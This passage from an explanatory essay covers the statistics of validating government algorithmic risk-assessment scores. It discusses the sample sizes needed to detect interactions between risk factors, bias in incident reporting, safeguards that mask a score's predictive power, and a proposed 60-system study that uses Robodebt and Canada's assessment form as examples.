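The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the square root of the variance, so it is twice as large for the interaction as for the main effect. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the study needs 4² = 16 times as many systems to detect the interaction as reliably as the main effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman popularized this result.

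Rare outcomes increase the required sample size. If serious harm occurs in 1% of systems without a factor and 3% of systems with it, researchers would need about 1,500 systems for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect an interaction of one percentage point, they would need about 24,500.

The multiple of 16 applies only when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. If harm occurs only when both factors are present, the interaction is twice as large as the main effect, and detecting either takes roughly the same sample size. So the most dangerous pairs are the easiest to detect, if someone knows which pair to test and enough systems have both factors. If each factor independently occurs in 10% of systems, only 1% have both, and the study needs almost eight times as many systems as one with equal groups.

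Incident databases collect rare harms from everywhere, but they depend heavily on news reports and omit systems that harmed nobody. Uneven reporting can make an interaction appear where none exists. For example, if journalists covered 50% of harmful systems with both risk factors, because those make a better story, but only 10% of other harmful systems, the database would overstate the harm from combining the factors.

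| Factors present | Harmful systems per 1,000 | Share reported | Reported per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| A only | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| B only | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Both | 40 | 50% | 20 |

Each factor actually doubles the risk, and the two together multiply it by four, so there is no multiplicative interaction. But in the reports, the two together appear to multiply it by 20.

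Reporting can also hide harm. Many Australians paid debts they didn't owe, and the government's accounts would have shown those payments as money recovered. Canada may eventually collect better data. *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026), an Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada consultation that closed in September, listed tracking serious AI incidents among five areas where the government might need to act. Incident reports would be much more useful for evaluating checklists if each one could be matched to the system's original assessment.

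### When the score changes the outcome

When a risk score triggers safeguards, those safeguards change the outcome data used to judge the score. Suppose that, without extra safeguards, 2% of Level 2 systems and 6% of Level 3 systems would cause serious harm. If the human decision-maker required at Level 3 prevents two-thirds of the harm at that level, the rate at both levels is 2%. A researcher who looked only at outcomes would conclude that the score doesn't predict harm, even though the higher-scoring systems were riskier without the safeguard.

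This can also hide an interaction. If two factors raise a system to Level 3 together but not separately, only systems with both get a human decision-maker. Those systems may then do less harm than systems with one factor, making the combination look safe.

Researchers can avoid some of this by comparing systems just above and just below a cut-off. On Canada's current form, systems with 84 and 85 points should be almost equally risky, but only the second needs a human decision-maker, so a difference in harm would mostly reflect the Level 3 safeguards. The comparison needs many systems near the cut-off, and it fails if departments adjust their answers to stay below it.

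### A study that could be done

A useful study could count ordinary wrongful decisions, which are common enough to measure in every system, so it would not have to wait for thousands of disasters.

Researchers could study 60 systems that several governments were about to launch, since Canada alone publishes too few assessments. They would fill in one fixed version of a form for every system, so that a point always meant the same thing, and seal three sets of predictions before launch. The first set would come from the plain sum. The second would add a fixed number of points to that sum for each of about five named combinations that applied. The third would come from experts who read the same documents without seeing the totals or each other's ratings.

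Past failures are a good source for the named combinations. One could be a debt based on an estimate that the person has to disprove. Another could be starting to recover money from people with no savings before an appeal. The researchers would have to fix the list of combinations and the points in advance, because with 60 systems and dozens of questions, they could always find some combination afterwards that seemed to work.

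After a year, independent officers would re-decide 500 randomly chosen cases from each system without seeing the original result. Random sampling would include people who were wronged and never complained. If a system's true error rate was 5%, the estimate would usually be within two percentage points of it. Officers would also record how much money each person lost and how long a correction took, so that a few ruinous mistakes could count for more than many trivial ones. At 20 minutes a case, all 30,000 cases would take about 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six people.

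The researchers could then compare how well the three methods rank systems, estimate the size of the risk and guide decisions. To test the size estimates, they would use half the systems to make a table that converts totals or expert ratings into expected harm, as some medical scores do, and check it on the other half. To test decisions, they would use each method to choose 15 systems for extra review and count how many of the 15 most harmful systems were among them. Every method would get the same number of reviews, because otherwise a method could do best by flagging every system.

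Small differences would still be hard to interpret. Suppose the two methods disagreed on five of the worst systems, and each time only the sum with named combinations flagged the system. If the methods were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the named combinations about one time in 32. A three-to-two split would be very weak evidence that either method was better.

Departments could separate each system's danger from the effect of its safeguards by first running it silently for a few weeks while officers made the real decisions. Its mistakes in that period would show what it would do without review. Researchers could also randomly assign extra reviewers to half of the systems, while keeping all required safeguards in place. That would directly test whether review helps more where the system makes more mistakes.

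The main weakness of this design is that it would probably miss the worst failures. If one system in 100 fails as badly as Robodebt did, there is a 55% chance that none of the 60 systems in the study would. The study could show which method better predicts everyday errors, but governments would still have to rely mostly on inquiries to learn about disasters.
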